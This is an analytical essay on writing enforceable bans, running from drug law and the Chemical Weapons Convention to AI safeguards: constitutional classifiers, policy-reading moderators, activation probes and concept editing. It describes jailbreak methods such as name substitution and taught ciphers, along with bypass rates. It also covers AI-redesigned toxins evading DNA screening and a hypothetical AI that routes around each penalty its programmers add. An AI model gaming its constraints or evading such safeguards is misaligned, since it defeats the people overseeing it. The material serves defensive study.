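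Filtering the training data also requires specifying what to remove. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built first searches for documents containing listed terms, then has a classifier read only those documents. This saves computing power, but a document with none of the terms stays in the training data without being checked by the classifier. That may matter little for a technical field, where it is hard to write anything useful without the vocabulary. It would matter more for Mario. If a developer deleted every caption containing his name but left thousands of pictures of him labelled "videogame plumber", the model would learn what he looks like without learning his name, and would draw him for anyone who typed those two words.

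## Prohibitions by definition and purpose, and the problem of substitutes

Even if a developer removed Mario from a model under every name and description, the model could still draw substitutes for him. Substitutes hardly matter in a copyright case, but they would defeat a school's ban on an energy drink called Zing if pupils could get their caffeine from a rival brand called Zap.

A pupil who asks a friend for "the stuff in the green can" is asking for Zing under another description. The ban already covers this, so the school only needs staff who can recognise a can of Zing. The pupil who buys Zap has kept to the rule, so to stop him the school has to change the rule. Reading the ban *de re*, as a rule about the drink however people describe it, doesn't help, because Zap is a different drink.

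In the notation used for Mario, T is the set of forbidden things. Let v measure how well something serves the purpose in question. A substitute t′ is outside T, but v(t′) is close to v(t) for some t in T. Even if a developer specified T exactly and recognised its members every time, v(t′) would be just as high.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that we should expect substitutes whenever a system searches for the best way to reach a goal. If the search ranks option X highest and the programmers add a penalty that covers X, the search moves to the next option, often an X′ that closely resembles X but barely escapes the penalty.

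The entry describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and organises files. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for any such plan. The AI then plans to use cocaine instead. They penalise every drug on the official schedule, and it considers researching a new one. They penalise giving people any psychoactive drug by force, and it plans to build a separate machine to give people the drugs, then to pay humans to do so, then to run advertisements for heroin. A penalty for persuading people to take drugs seems to work, until the AI finds a way to alter brains directly.

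Each penalty in the story works at first. Let Uᵢ be the system's scoring rule in round i, and Xᵢ the option that scores highest. The programmers dislike Xᵢ, so they add a penalty Pᵢ, which gives a new rule, Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ. The highest-scoring available option now looks acceptable, but once the system can consider more options, the top scorer is again one the programmers dislike. A test run right after the patch is therefore weak evidence of how the system will behave later.

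Heavier penalties don't prevent substitution. Suppose a canteen's ordering program scores drinks by how alert they make the pupils, giving Zing 10 points, Zap 9.8, coffee 9 and orange juice 4. Subtracting 100 points from Zing makes the program order Zap, and so does subtracting a million. If the canteen penalises Zap and coffee too, the program orders orange juice, but it will switch to a caffeinated lemonade that scores 9.5 if a supplier offers one.

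Something like this happened with Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used in the early 1980s to design fleets for a naval wargame. Eurisko held warships back as fuel tenders so that damaged ships could trade places with them. The tournament's directors changed the rules to slow these exchanges down. One loophole in the new rules allowed a design in which a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility. Lenat reported that the changes had introduced more loopholes than they removed.

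### Where the argument could fail

Arbital gives three preconditions. First, the system must be running a search in which options other than X can meet the criterion that favoured X. Second, the domain must be too rich for anyone to be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours of X. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a programmer can check every square and confirm that no other works like the centre. Third, the system must lack an exact account of what is valuable in the domain. Chess is a rich game, but nobody has to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning, because the rules determine which final positions are wins.

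Commenting on the entry, a reader called Paul objected that a system built to maximise something, minus an improvised penalty, looks doomed for many other reasons, so sensible people won't build one. The entry's author expected other designs to end up searching in much the same way. When a capability is banned, though, a user can do the searching instead of the model, by asking for one thing after another until the system allows an adequate substitute.

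The weakest step is Arbital's inference that a set of examples labelled "not this kind of thing" probably won't cover everything people meant to exclude. Its example is "poisonous", which is one word to us, although the boundary between poisonous and harmless molecules is extremely complicated. But a boundary can be very hard to write out and still be learnable. Nobody can write an exact rule for which pictures show cats, yet image models learned to recognise cats from examples.

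Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, based a reply on this possibility. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its owner adds the patch "don't break any white vases". It then breaks a blue one and a red one, and each gets its own patch. Armstrong suggested that the robot should treat the patches as evidence of what general behaviour they are meant to prevent. It could conclude that it shouldn't break vases at all. Even the patch about white vases requires some learning of this kind, since the robot has to apply it in every room and in all lighting.

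Armstrong hoped that patches in a few areas might let a system infer restrictions in quite different areas, but left open whether enough examples could make this work. The system may also infer the wrong rule. If the owner adds a patch only after seeing broken china, the patches fit "don't let the owner see broken china" as well as "don't break vases". A current language model could easily state what the vase patches have in common, but the vase example can't show whether a system would act on that understanding when its training rewards something else.

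Arbital proposes keeping an AI within "conservative categories" of strategies and goals that people have approved, instead of letting it consider everything outside a list of bans. A canteen program limited to water, milk and orange juice will never order Zap or the caffeinated lemonade, even if nobody foresaw either drink. The approved categories still have borderline cases. If a supplier adds caffeine to orange juice, the program needs to treat the result as unapproved until somebody checks it. The canteen also goes without harmless new drinks until somebody approves them.

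### Five ways to write the school's ban

People who obey the letter of a law often behave like Arbital's imaginary AI, as the entry notes. Drug law has many examples, because a chemist can slightly change a forbidden molecule and get a new one with much the same effect. Legislators have responded by defining what they forbid in different ways. The table applies the main kinds of definition to the school, assuming that everyone except the chemistry teacher intends to drink what they bring in.

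| Item | By name: no Zing | By structure: no drink containing caffeine | By similarity: nothing much like Zing in ingredients and effect | By effect: no drink that acts as a stimulant | By purpose: no drink brought in for use as a stimulant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zing in a plain bottle, to stay awake in class | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Zap, for the same reason | Allowed | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned |
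| A drink with a newly invented stimulant, for the same reason | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear | Banned | Banned |
| Decaffeinated coffee with a trace of caffeine, for the taste | Allowed | Banned | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Zing that a chemistry teacher will analyse | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned | Allowed |

The last column gives the result the school would want in every row, but only because the table includes each person's reason for bringing the drink. A staff member who finds a bottle while searching a bag doesn't learn that reason from the search.

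### Drugs listed by name

The US Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five lists, called schedules, and the Attorney General can add a drug by issuing a rule. The names on the schedules mostly stand for chemical kinds, as "caffeine" does, so they cover a listed substance under any brand name. Stephen McFadden, a seller in New York, marketed his powders as "Alpha", "Speed" and "The New Up", but a laboratory could identify the compounds in them.

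Drug schedules that list a compound by name don't cover similar compounds. Keenan (2016), in *United States of America v. Stephen Dominick McFadden*, a federal appeals court opinion, recounts that the government added two of McFadden's three compounds to the schedules in October 2011. McFadden destroyed his stock of both as soon as he heard, but kept selling the third until his arrest the following February.

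The same thing happened in Britain. In *R v Chapman & Ors*, the Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales, Burnett (2017), described the process of adding new drugs to the British list as cumbersome. He said it encouraged producers to stay ahead of the law by developing new drugs or slightly altering old ones.

When drugs are listed by name, officials usually examine each one before banning it, which limits over-blocking. They can also treat similar drugs differently. Fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, has recognised uses in treating pain, so it is in Schedule II, where doctors can prescribe it. Drugs in Schedule I can be used for hardly anything except approved research.

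### A class defined by structure

The U.S. Congress's *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) added a family of chemicals to Schedule I. A substance belongs to the family if it differs from fentanyl by one or more of five types of change to the molecule. The Attorney General may publish a list of members, but a substance that fits the definition is illegal even if the list omits it, so the ban covers new members of the family before anyone has named them.

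Earlier decisions had generally named specific substances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025). The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces the schedules, first used the class definition in a temporary order in February 2018. The class contains thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do to people. This seems to have kept the DEA from making the order permanent on its own, so Congress eventually made it permanent.

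Critics call the definition too broad because it may include chemicals with no effect, and too narrow because it leaves out dangerous opioids that have a different structure or differ from fentanyl in a way it doesn't list. A 2019 bill would have defined a class by the molecular reactions that produce its members' effects, which would have covered opioids with quite different structures. Other bills would have created a quick way to remove harmless members of the family from control. The 2025 Act doesn't include one, but the DEA can still remove them through its slower, ordinary process. The Act also makes research on Schedule I drugs easier, which should help scientists identify harmless members.

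Whether a substance fits the structural definition is mostly a matter for chemists, who can settle it without asking why anyone made the substance. Commentators disagreed, though, about how older sentencing provisions applied to the new class. Those provisions set minimum sentences for offences involving large amounts of fentanyl or "any analogue" of it. Congress wrote into the Act that those minimum sentences cover the new class. It also endorsed the reading of one of the older provisions that a federal court gave in *United States v. McCray* in 2018.

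### Similarity to a listed drug

Congress had tried a broader definition in the Analogue Act of 1986, which covers substances that no schedule lists. An analogue has a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug in Schedule I or II. It must also have a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the person dealing in it must claim or intend that it has one. Federal law treats an analogue intended for human consumption as a Schedule I drug.

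This definition can cover a substance as soon as it is invented. It also covers more substances as the government adds drugs to Schedule I or II, because prosecutors can compare a new substance with any drug on those schedules. But the Act sets no threshold for substantial similarity, so two chemists could agree on the exact structures of two molecules and still disagree about whether they are similar enough. The DEA has said that treating unlisted opioids as analogues may be a less effective way to control them in practice than listing them.

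It was also arguable how many conditions a substance had to meet. The statute lists structure, actual effect, and claimed or intended effect in three clauses, with an "or" before the last. If a similar effect alone were enough, a court might have to consider whether very strong coffee was an analogue of a listed stimulant. In McFadden's case, the government accepted that it had to prove both a similar structure and a similar effect, whether actual, claimed or intended.

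### What McFadden had to know

McFadden supplied a video shop in Charlottesville, Virginia, with powders sold as "bath salts", a common name for certain synthetic stimulants. The shop's owner paid $15 a gram and charged customers $30 to $70. Police bought from the shop twice through an informant, and the owner then agreed to make five purchases from McFadden while they recorded her calls. On the telephone, McFadden compared his products to cocaine and crystal meth, but some of his labels read "not for human consumption". Others stated that the packet contained none of the controlled substances listed, nor any analogues of them.

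He told the trial court that he hadn't known the law covered his products. The judge instructed the jurors that they could convict if he had knowingly distributed something with the relevant effect and meant people to consume it. They convicted him on all nine counts, and he received 33 months in prison on each, to be served at the same time. The appeals court upheld the verdict, holding that the only state of mind the Analogue Act required was intent that people consume the product.

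The Supreme Court disagreed in *McFadden v. United States* (2015, text on FindLaw). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a defendant must know he is dealing with "a controlled substance", and that prosecutors can prove this in either of two ways. They can show he knew that the law controlled the substance, even if he didn't know which substance it was, so a courier who knows his white powder is on the schedules is guilty even if he can't name it. Or they can show he knew which substance he had, even if he didn't know that the law controlled it. Someone who knows he is selling heroin is therefore guilty even if he has never heard of the schedules. For an analogue, this second method requires showing that he knew the features that make it an analogue.

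The Court thus rejected both parties' positions. The government had argued that a defendant need only know that some law regulated the substance. Thomas replied that "controlled substance" covers only drugs on the federal schedules and their analogues. McFadden had argued that prosecutors must always show knowledge of the analogue's features, a rule that would have acquitted a courier who knew only that his powder was illegal. He also argued that the Act would be unconstitutionally vague on any other reading. Thomas found the statute unambiguous and added that a knowledge requirement reduces vagueness in any case.

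Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but thought that knowing a substance's identity shouldn't be enough, because the word "knowingly" also requires knowledge of its legal status. He named two cough suppressants that people also take as recreational drugs and asked readers which one was a controlled substance. A person could know exactly which of the two he had and still not know that the law controlled it.

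The Supreme Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the faulty instruction had mattered. Keenan concluded that a jury might have believed McFadden thought his business was legal. He had checked the DEA's website, which listed the controlled drugs but at that time gave no warning about analogues, and he had refused to sell the two newly listed compounds even when an undercover agent asked for them. But the recorded calls proved overwhelmingly that he knew what his products were and what they did. Checking the list also counted against him, because it showed that he knew his products' chemistry well enough to compare them with the listed drugs. The appeals court upheld six convictions and vacated the three for shipments made before the first recorded call.

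The ruling also led the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, to reverse a conspiracy conviction over a synthetic cannabis compound because the trial judge had not required proof that the defendant knew the compound was an analogue.

The Court's two kinds of knowledge also help in judging a model's mistakes. A model may recognise that a request falls under some ban without identifying exactly what the user wants, and that is reason enough to refuse or to ask. Or it may identify the thing exactly without recognising that it is forbidden. A developer can fix the second failure by giving the model the list, but a longer list does little for a model that can't identify the thing. Roberts's objection is somewhat persuasive here too, because a model that draws a minor cartoon character on request may identify him correctly and still have no way to tell that its developer has banned him.

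### A ban by effect, with exemptions

The UK Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* defines a substance as psychoactive if it can affect someone's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system, whatever its chemical structure. This definition covers new drugs, but it would also cover tea, so the Act exempts alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food, medicinal products and drugs that other laws already control.

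The design is close to Arbital's proposal in that it bans everything with a certain effect unless it belongs to an approved category. It shares the drawback that the approved list has to anticipate harmless things. Barrister Blogger's *The Psychoactive Substances Act is a bad law* (2016) accepts that the definition is probably broad enough to cover flowers, incense and air freshener, though nobody expected florists to be prosecuted.

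The offences are narrower than the definition. Possessing a psychoactive substance is not in itself a crime outside prison. To convict someone of possession with intent to supply, prosecutors must show that he knew or suspected the substance was psychoactive and meant to supply it to be consumed for that effect, which a florist does not. Although Parliament defined the substances by effect, the law therefore separates guilty from innocent sellers largely by their purpose.

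The first serious problem was with nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, which dentists use as an anaesthetic and caterers use to whip cream. The government had meant the Act to cover its recreational use. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government says nitrous oxide is still illegal despite prosecution failures* reports that judges dismissed two cases in August 2017 because the gas might be exempt as a medical product. Four people already convicted over the gas then asked the Court of Appeal for permission to appeal.

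Burnett and two other judges turned them down. They held that the same chemical can be a medicinal product in one setting and not in another, depending on its composition, use, extent of distribution and risks. One of the men had 408 canisters in his car and 13,800 in a storage unit, and said nearly all of them were for his small catering business. The canisters had been made for catering, and the men meant to supply the gas for fun, not health. Because of these facts, the gas fell outside the exemption, "whatever label may have been on the boxes".

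That decision left the central definition in dispute. The pharmacologist David Nutt had prepared a report for the four men arguing that nobody had proved nitrous oxide psychoactive in the Act's sense. The court declined to consider it because its job was to review convictions, not to decide scientific facts. The London barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2017) called the definition vague and too broad. The Court of Appeal returned to the meaning of a psychoactive effect in August 2018, as The Conversation's *We predicted banning legal highs wouldn’t work* notes. In November 2023 the government went back to the older method for nitrous oxide, adding it by name to the list of controlled drugs.

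The Act may still have achieved most of its aims. A 2018 Home Office review, as summarised by the United Nations drugs office (UNODC), found that far fewer adults were using new psychoactive substances than before the Act, mainly because use fell among people aged 16 to 24. A comparison over time can't show how much of the fall the Act caused. The review also found that chemists continued to develop new substances, that street dealers had begun to supply them, and that some users might have switched to other harmful drugs. Sellers could no longer escape the law by altering a molecule, but they could sell in secret, which a better definition doesn't prevent.

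### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, defines chemical weapons partly by purpose. It counts any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is one whose chemical action on living things can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

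The criterion lets the treaty cover chemicals with ordinary uses. Chlorine purifies drinking water, and a ban on possessing it would do far more harm than good, but an army that releases it to injure people is using a chemical weapon. The criterion also covers chemicals that nobody had invented or publicly identified when diplomats wrote the treaty. The nerve agent used in the 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, was not on any of the treaty's lists, but using it was still a breach.

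The treaty does list chemicals by name, in three schedules, but these determine which chemicals governments must declare and which factories inspectors visit. States may not use unlisted chemicals as weapons either, even though inspectors don't routinely look for them. After the Salisbury attack, the member states added the family of agents involved to the schedules, which changed what governments had to declare but not what the treaty prohibited.

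With this division of labour, the scope of the ban doesn't depend on a list of names. An inspector can check whether a plant holds a listed chemical, but she can't observe an intention. The condition about types and quantities gives her something she can observe, because a few drums of chlorine are consistent with running a swimming pool and a large stock beside empty artillery shells is not. The jury that heard about 13,800 canisters in a caterer's storage unit could reason similarly.

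The limits of permitted purposes can be disputed, as those of approved categories can. For years, governments disagreed about whether "law enforcement" allowed police to use sprays that act on the central nervous system. The member states decided in 2021 that it did not. Without that decision, a government could have kept such chemicals, and perhaps developed them further, under a purpose the treaty permits.

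A purpose rule is harder to apply to a request typed into an AI system. The user can state any purpose, and the system usually can't check it by inspecting a factory or counting canisters. It may have a record of her earlier requests, which is evidence somewhat like quantity, but people with innocent and harmful purposes often make the same requests. A developer who adopts a purpose rule without any such evidence will in practice be applying a rule about stated purposes.

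### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, many of whom check each order against lists of known dangerous sequences. AI protein design tools create a problem for this screening because they can produce substitutes that the lists may miss. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues examined whether the suppliers' screening software could still recognise proteins of concern after AI had redesigned them. They found that the existing software couldn't do so reliably, and they worked with its makers on a fix.

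According to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, one screening program flagged only about 23% of the redesigned versions before the fix, and the average across programs afterwards was 72%. The team's companion report, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives an average of 97% after the fix for the versions most likely to work. The 23% describes one program, while the later figures are averages, and the 97% leaves out versions that probably wouldn't work, so the figures can't be read as a single improvement. The team also used computers to judge which versions were likely to work, so some it counted as dangerous may have been harmless.

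Microsoft, where several of the researchers work, calls the effort the Paraphrase Project. A paraphrase expresses the same content in other words, but a redesigned protein is a different molecule that may do the same job, so it is closer to Zap than to "the stuff in the green can". Among molecules that differ from a listed one, suppliers need to stop only those that keep its function, so the 97% matters more to them than the 72%. Both rates apply only to screened orders, and eWeek reports that some suppliers don't screen at all.

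## Rule-based classifiers and targets located inside the model

A school that bans drinks brought in as stimulants still needs someone to decide whether each bottle breaks the rule. An AI service may have to make millions of such decisions a day, so developers automate them. Some train a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, on examples of what a written rule forbids and permits. Others give a model the text of the rule along with each case. Researchers have also tried to locate the forbidden subject in the numbers a model computes as it processes and generates text.

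### From a written rule to a classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers from rules. The rules, called a constitution, list classes of forbidden and permitted content. A language model with no refusal training writes example requests and answers for each class. Programs then translate and paraphrase these examples and disguise them in ways people use to get around safeguards. One classifier learns to judge the user's request, and another reads the answer as it is generated and can stop it partway.

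A studio could do the same for Mario. The name would help most at the start, because the model writing the examples already has information about Mario and can produce "Luigi's twin brother" without being given the phrase. For a character announced last week, the studio would have to supply a description. A definition would settle cases that the name leaves open, such as whether a red cap on a hat stand counts as Mario. Examples marked as permitted would show where the class ends. If they included Luigi, the classifier would learn that the rule doesn't cover all Nintendo characters, which is a practical answer to the qua problem.

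Adding examples written from the permitted classes improved robustness by more than 40%, even though the training data already contained ordinary harmless text. A classifier trained on harmless chemistry can flag weaker signs of harmful chemistry without blocking more students. The permitted classes also include bad things that this rule doesn't cover, such as making a fake ID, and removing those examples made the classifiers worse. Starting from a model with general safety training also made them worse, probably because what it had already learned to treat as harmful conflicted with the narrower rule.

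Sharma and colleagues also had to decide whether each reworded request in their tests was still the same request. They kept a rewording only if an unguarded model's answer to it overlapped enough with the answer to the original. In the terms used for Mario, they checked whether both requests reached the same target, not whether both referred to it.

### Where the rules get their meaning

Sharma and colleagues published an example constitution that covers chemical weapons. Its main rule applies to conversations about chemicals on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A newly invented nerve agent would fall outside that rule's wording until somebody added it to the schedule, even though the treaty's own ban also covers unlisted chemicals.

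The instructions to the classifier partly fill this gap. They cover any conversation containing information that could help someone cause "widespread harm" with chemical weapons, whichever chemical it concerns. But they don't define how much harm is widespread, or what counts as the "very basic or vague information" about such weapons that they permit. In practice, the classifier learns which explanations count as basic from examples written by a model. A developer who knows the rules therefore still has to test the classifier to find out where the boundary lies.

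### Block rates, wrongful refusals and cost

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to bypass Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. False alarms were far more common on questions close to the forbidden subject. The classifiers blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam-style test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder test.

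Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack an earlier prototype. In more than 3,000 hours of attempts, none of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a field.

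In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate classifiers for requests and answers with one that reads the whole exchange. To save money, they then had a cheaper classifier screen everything and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final system, this first screen is a probe that reads the model's internal states. In the table, an attack is a serious breach if it got more than five of eight test questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

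| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious breaches | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

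The saving in compute is clear, and Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at about 1%. The evidence on robustness is weaker because there were few breaches. If reading the whole exchange had made no difference, a split at least as favourable as 13 to 2 would still have occurred about one time in four. The systems also guarded different models, and the contest's questions changed between rounds. Experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for the system in the third row.

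Anthropic reports that refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the older design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from something other than the new design, perhaps different thresholds.

Later releases show how a developer's choice of threshold affects harmless requests. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately blocks some requests it believes are harmless, as a safety margin, and that this margin is larger for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist who asked the model "What is protein?" in June 2026 got a weaker model instead. Anthropic also retrained its cybersecurity classifier to stop one reported method of bypassing it. The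 new version blocked that method more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless programming work.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier on new examples. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, because Anthropic considers these subjects "dual-use", meaning the same work can help or harm. The more detailed definition reduced over-blocking of patients and students, but it didn't enable the classifier to determine what a professional biologist intended.

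### Models that read the rule each time

A trained classifier needs new examples and retraining whenever the rule changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model released in October 2025, takes the rule as text along with the content to judge, and reasons about both before classifying the content. A moderator can change the rule and apply the new version the same day.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria and four to six short examples near the boundary. It suggests 400 to 600 tokens and warns against vague words such as "generally" and "usually". But its own sample policy defines spam as "unsolicited, repetitive, deceptive, or low-value promotional content" without saying what makes a promotion low-value. The examples help a little by treating "This tool changes lives" as acceptable and a stranger's advertisement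 for a course as spam.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger version of the model a score of 46.3% on an internal test, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5 Thinking. The test presents several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the verdict is right for all of them. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score about 47%, so the result is compatible with fairly good accuracy on single rules. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better, and that the model is too slow and expensive to check everything on a large platform.

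A model might also recognise objectionable content without relying much on the policy. *LPG* (2026) tests for this by deleting only the rules that a text breaks, so that the correct verdict becomes "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict correctly in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, trained specifically to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. It usually still flagged texts that broke none of the remaining rules. Yet when the researchers removed the whole policy, the models classified almost everything as safe. The presence of a policy seems to have made DynaGuard more likely to flag texts, while its verdicts depended largely on what it had learned in training.

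*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) pairs each image with two different policies and gives credit only if the model judges the image correctly under both. A studio could test a Mario rule this way by showing the model a picture of Luigi under a ban on Mario and then under a ban on all Nintendo characters. *SafePyramid* (2026) calls policy-reading safeguards an under-defined field because researchers don't agree on what applying a policy involves or which abilities to test.

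### Judging the request or judging the answer

OpenAI's sample spam policy gives each text two labels, one for whether it is spam and one for whether it is a request for spam. "Write a sales blast message with 10 links" is a request for spam but isn't spam itself. An advertisement with a link to a shop is spam but doesn't request anything. A filter with only one of these labels would miss either requests for spam or spam itself.

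Checking the output is attractive because users can request the same thing in countless ways. A checker can examine a finished picture of Mario without using the prompt, whether the user typed "Mario", "Gus" or "videogame, plumber". It needs criteria for what Mario looks like and how many of his features are too many, as well as information about any licence the studio holds for some pictures of him. These requirements don't depend on the user's wording, so for pictures this approach comes close to removing the problem of descriptions.

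Text is harder because an answer's meaning can depend on the request. If a user explains that "Gus" means Mario and asks for a story about Gus, a checker that processes only the story may not flag it. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers used such substitutions against the first classifiers, and that the classifier for answers sometimes couldn't interpret the result. Their replacement evaluates each part of an answer together with the preceding conversation, so it can use the user's explanation of the substitution, as the model does.

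As another defence, the first classifiers flagged any conversation in which a user tried to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the purpose. This rule blocks many of the re-encodings in the impossibility theorem of Glukhov and colleagues, though not those that two people agreed on elsewhere. It also blocks a novelist who wants help with an invented language.

Enforcing some rules requires facts that aren't in the conversation. To enforce a rule against revealing the prizewinner's address, a checker needs the identity of the raffle winner, which the request and the answer may both omit. A checker for cyberattacks needs information about whether a computer's owner agreed to have it tested. The developer has to connect the checker to a source that has these facts or accept the user's word.

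When a classifier checks an answer as it appears, some content also gets out before the classifier stops it. Sharma and colleagues cut off each blocked answer at the point where their classifier would have stopped it, and found that about 1.2% of 10,000 attacks had already produced something harmful. Checking requests can prevent the answer from starting. In a sample of attacks against the prototype, about 14% succeeded when Claude's own training was the only defense. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the answer classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

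### Reading the model's internal states

A model that is about to draw on what it knows about Mario must represent him somehow, even if his name appears nowhere in the conversation. A probe tries to detect such a representation directly. At each token t, the model has already computed a long list of numbers, ψₜ. The probe multiplies each by a learned weight, adds them up and turns the total into a probability:

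p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

where σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Because the model has done most of the work, this is very cheap. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a medium-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe's training averages the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm, and it relies mostly on the passages the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. On about 7,000 recorded attacks, a probe that read every layer of the model let only about 1.4% succeed, nearly matching a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

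Anthropic says that attackers find internal states much harder to manipulate than final outputs. That is plausible, but the published tests don't isolate the effect of wording. The training examples included paraphrases, and the recorded attacks came from people whose attempts weren't in the probe's training data, so the probe can handle some unfamiliar phrasing. In the earlier *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a probe for harm gave harmful requests nearly the same score with and without alarming words. But neither experiment replaced the name in a request with a description and compared the scores. That comparison would be needed to show that a probe detects the subject rather than vocabulary that tends to come with it.

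### Whether a name and a description meet inside the model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) provides the most direct evidence that a description can activate a model's internal representation of the thing described. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which describes Texas without naming it. Before answering "Austin", the model activated internal features that also respond to other mentions of Texas. When the researchers replaced these with the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which indicates that it was using its representation of the state to find the capital.

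In the same experiment, Lindsey and colleagues found a second, more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the first. A safeguard that suppressed the representation of Texas might therefore not stop every answer that depends on knowing the state. They said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas case shows what can happen without establishing how often it does.

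Sometimes a model can't produce a name from a description. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 on many celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, 79% of the time, but it could name the celebrity from the parent's name only 33% of the time. They also trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that the models couldn't go from B back to A. The problem arises with facts learned in training, since models can usually reverse a sentence that is in the prompt.

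*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" doesn't always follow from "A is B". Mario is a video game plumber, but other characters could be too. An image model that draws him for anyone who types "videogame, plumber" is in a sense making this invalid reversal. A fair test of the reversal curse uses a relation with a definite inverse, such as "is the mother of" and "is the child of".

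The reversal curse still affects models that learn to write from left to right, but its cause is clearer than it was in 2023. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) trained models on controlled sets of facts and found that they had learned the inverse relations. The failures came from the order in which the training text presented the two things in each fact. Models trained on facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions. Models that don't write from left to right, such as diffusion language models, seem less affected.

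Training data will usually contain both orders for a famous subject, so a description should often lead to the same knowledge as the name. It may not contain both for an obscure subject, which fits ShadowBench's finding that the gap between named and unnamed questions is larger for little-known people. The reversal curse still gives a developer little protection, because a model that can't get from a description to a name may have learned other facts in connection with the description. A safeguard that looks for the representation produced by the name would miss those facts too.

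### Rank-One Concept Redirection

Ye and colleagues, who built the ORT benchmark, propose a method called Rank-One Concept Redirection (ROCR), which changes what a model retrieves when it processes a name. Each layer of a language model contains a block that turns the incoming information into a pattern of activity, k. A weight matrix, W, converts this pattern into an output, v = Wk, which the model adds to its running state, h. ROCR changes W in one early layer, for example to make the model confuse Stephen King with Donald Trump.

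1. Run five sentences containing "Stephen King" through the model, record the pattern at the last token of his name and average the results. Call the average k_f and the output it normally produces v_f.
2. Record the model's running state for King, h_f, and for Trump, h_t. The new output should be v_r = v_f + (h_t − h_f), which moves the state from one man to the other.
3. Change W so that k_f produces v_r, while the patterns from 100,000 Wikipedia entries keep producing what they did before.

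The third step has an exact solution, so the model needs no further training. Let R = v_r − v_f be the desired change in output, let P be a matrix that removes every direction used by the Wikipedia patterns, and let I be the identity matrix. The change to the weights is

Δ = R k_fᵀP (k_f k_fᵀP + I)⁻¹

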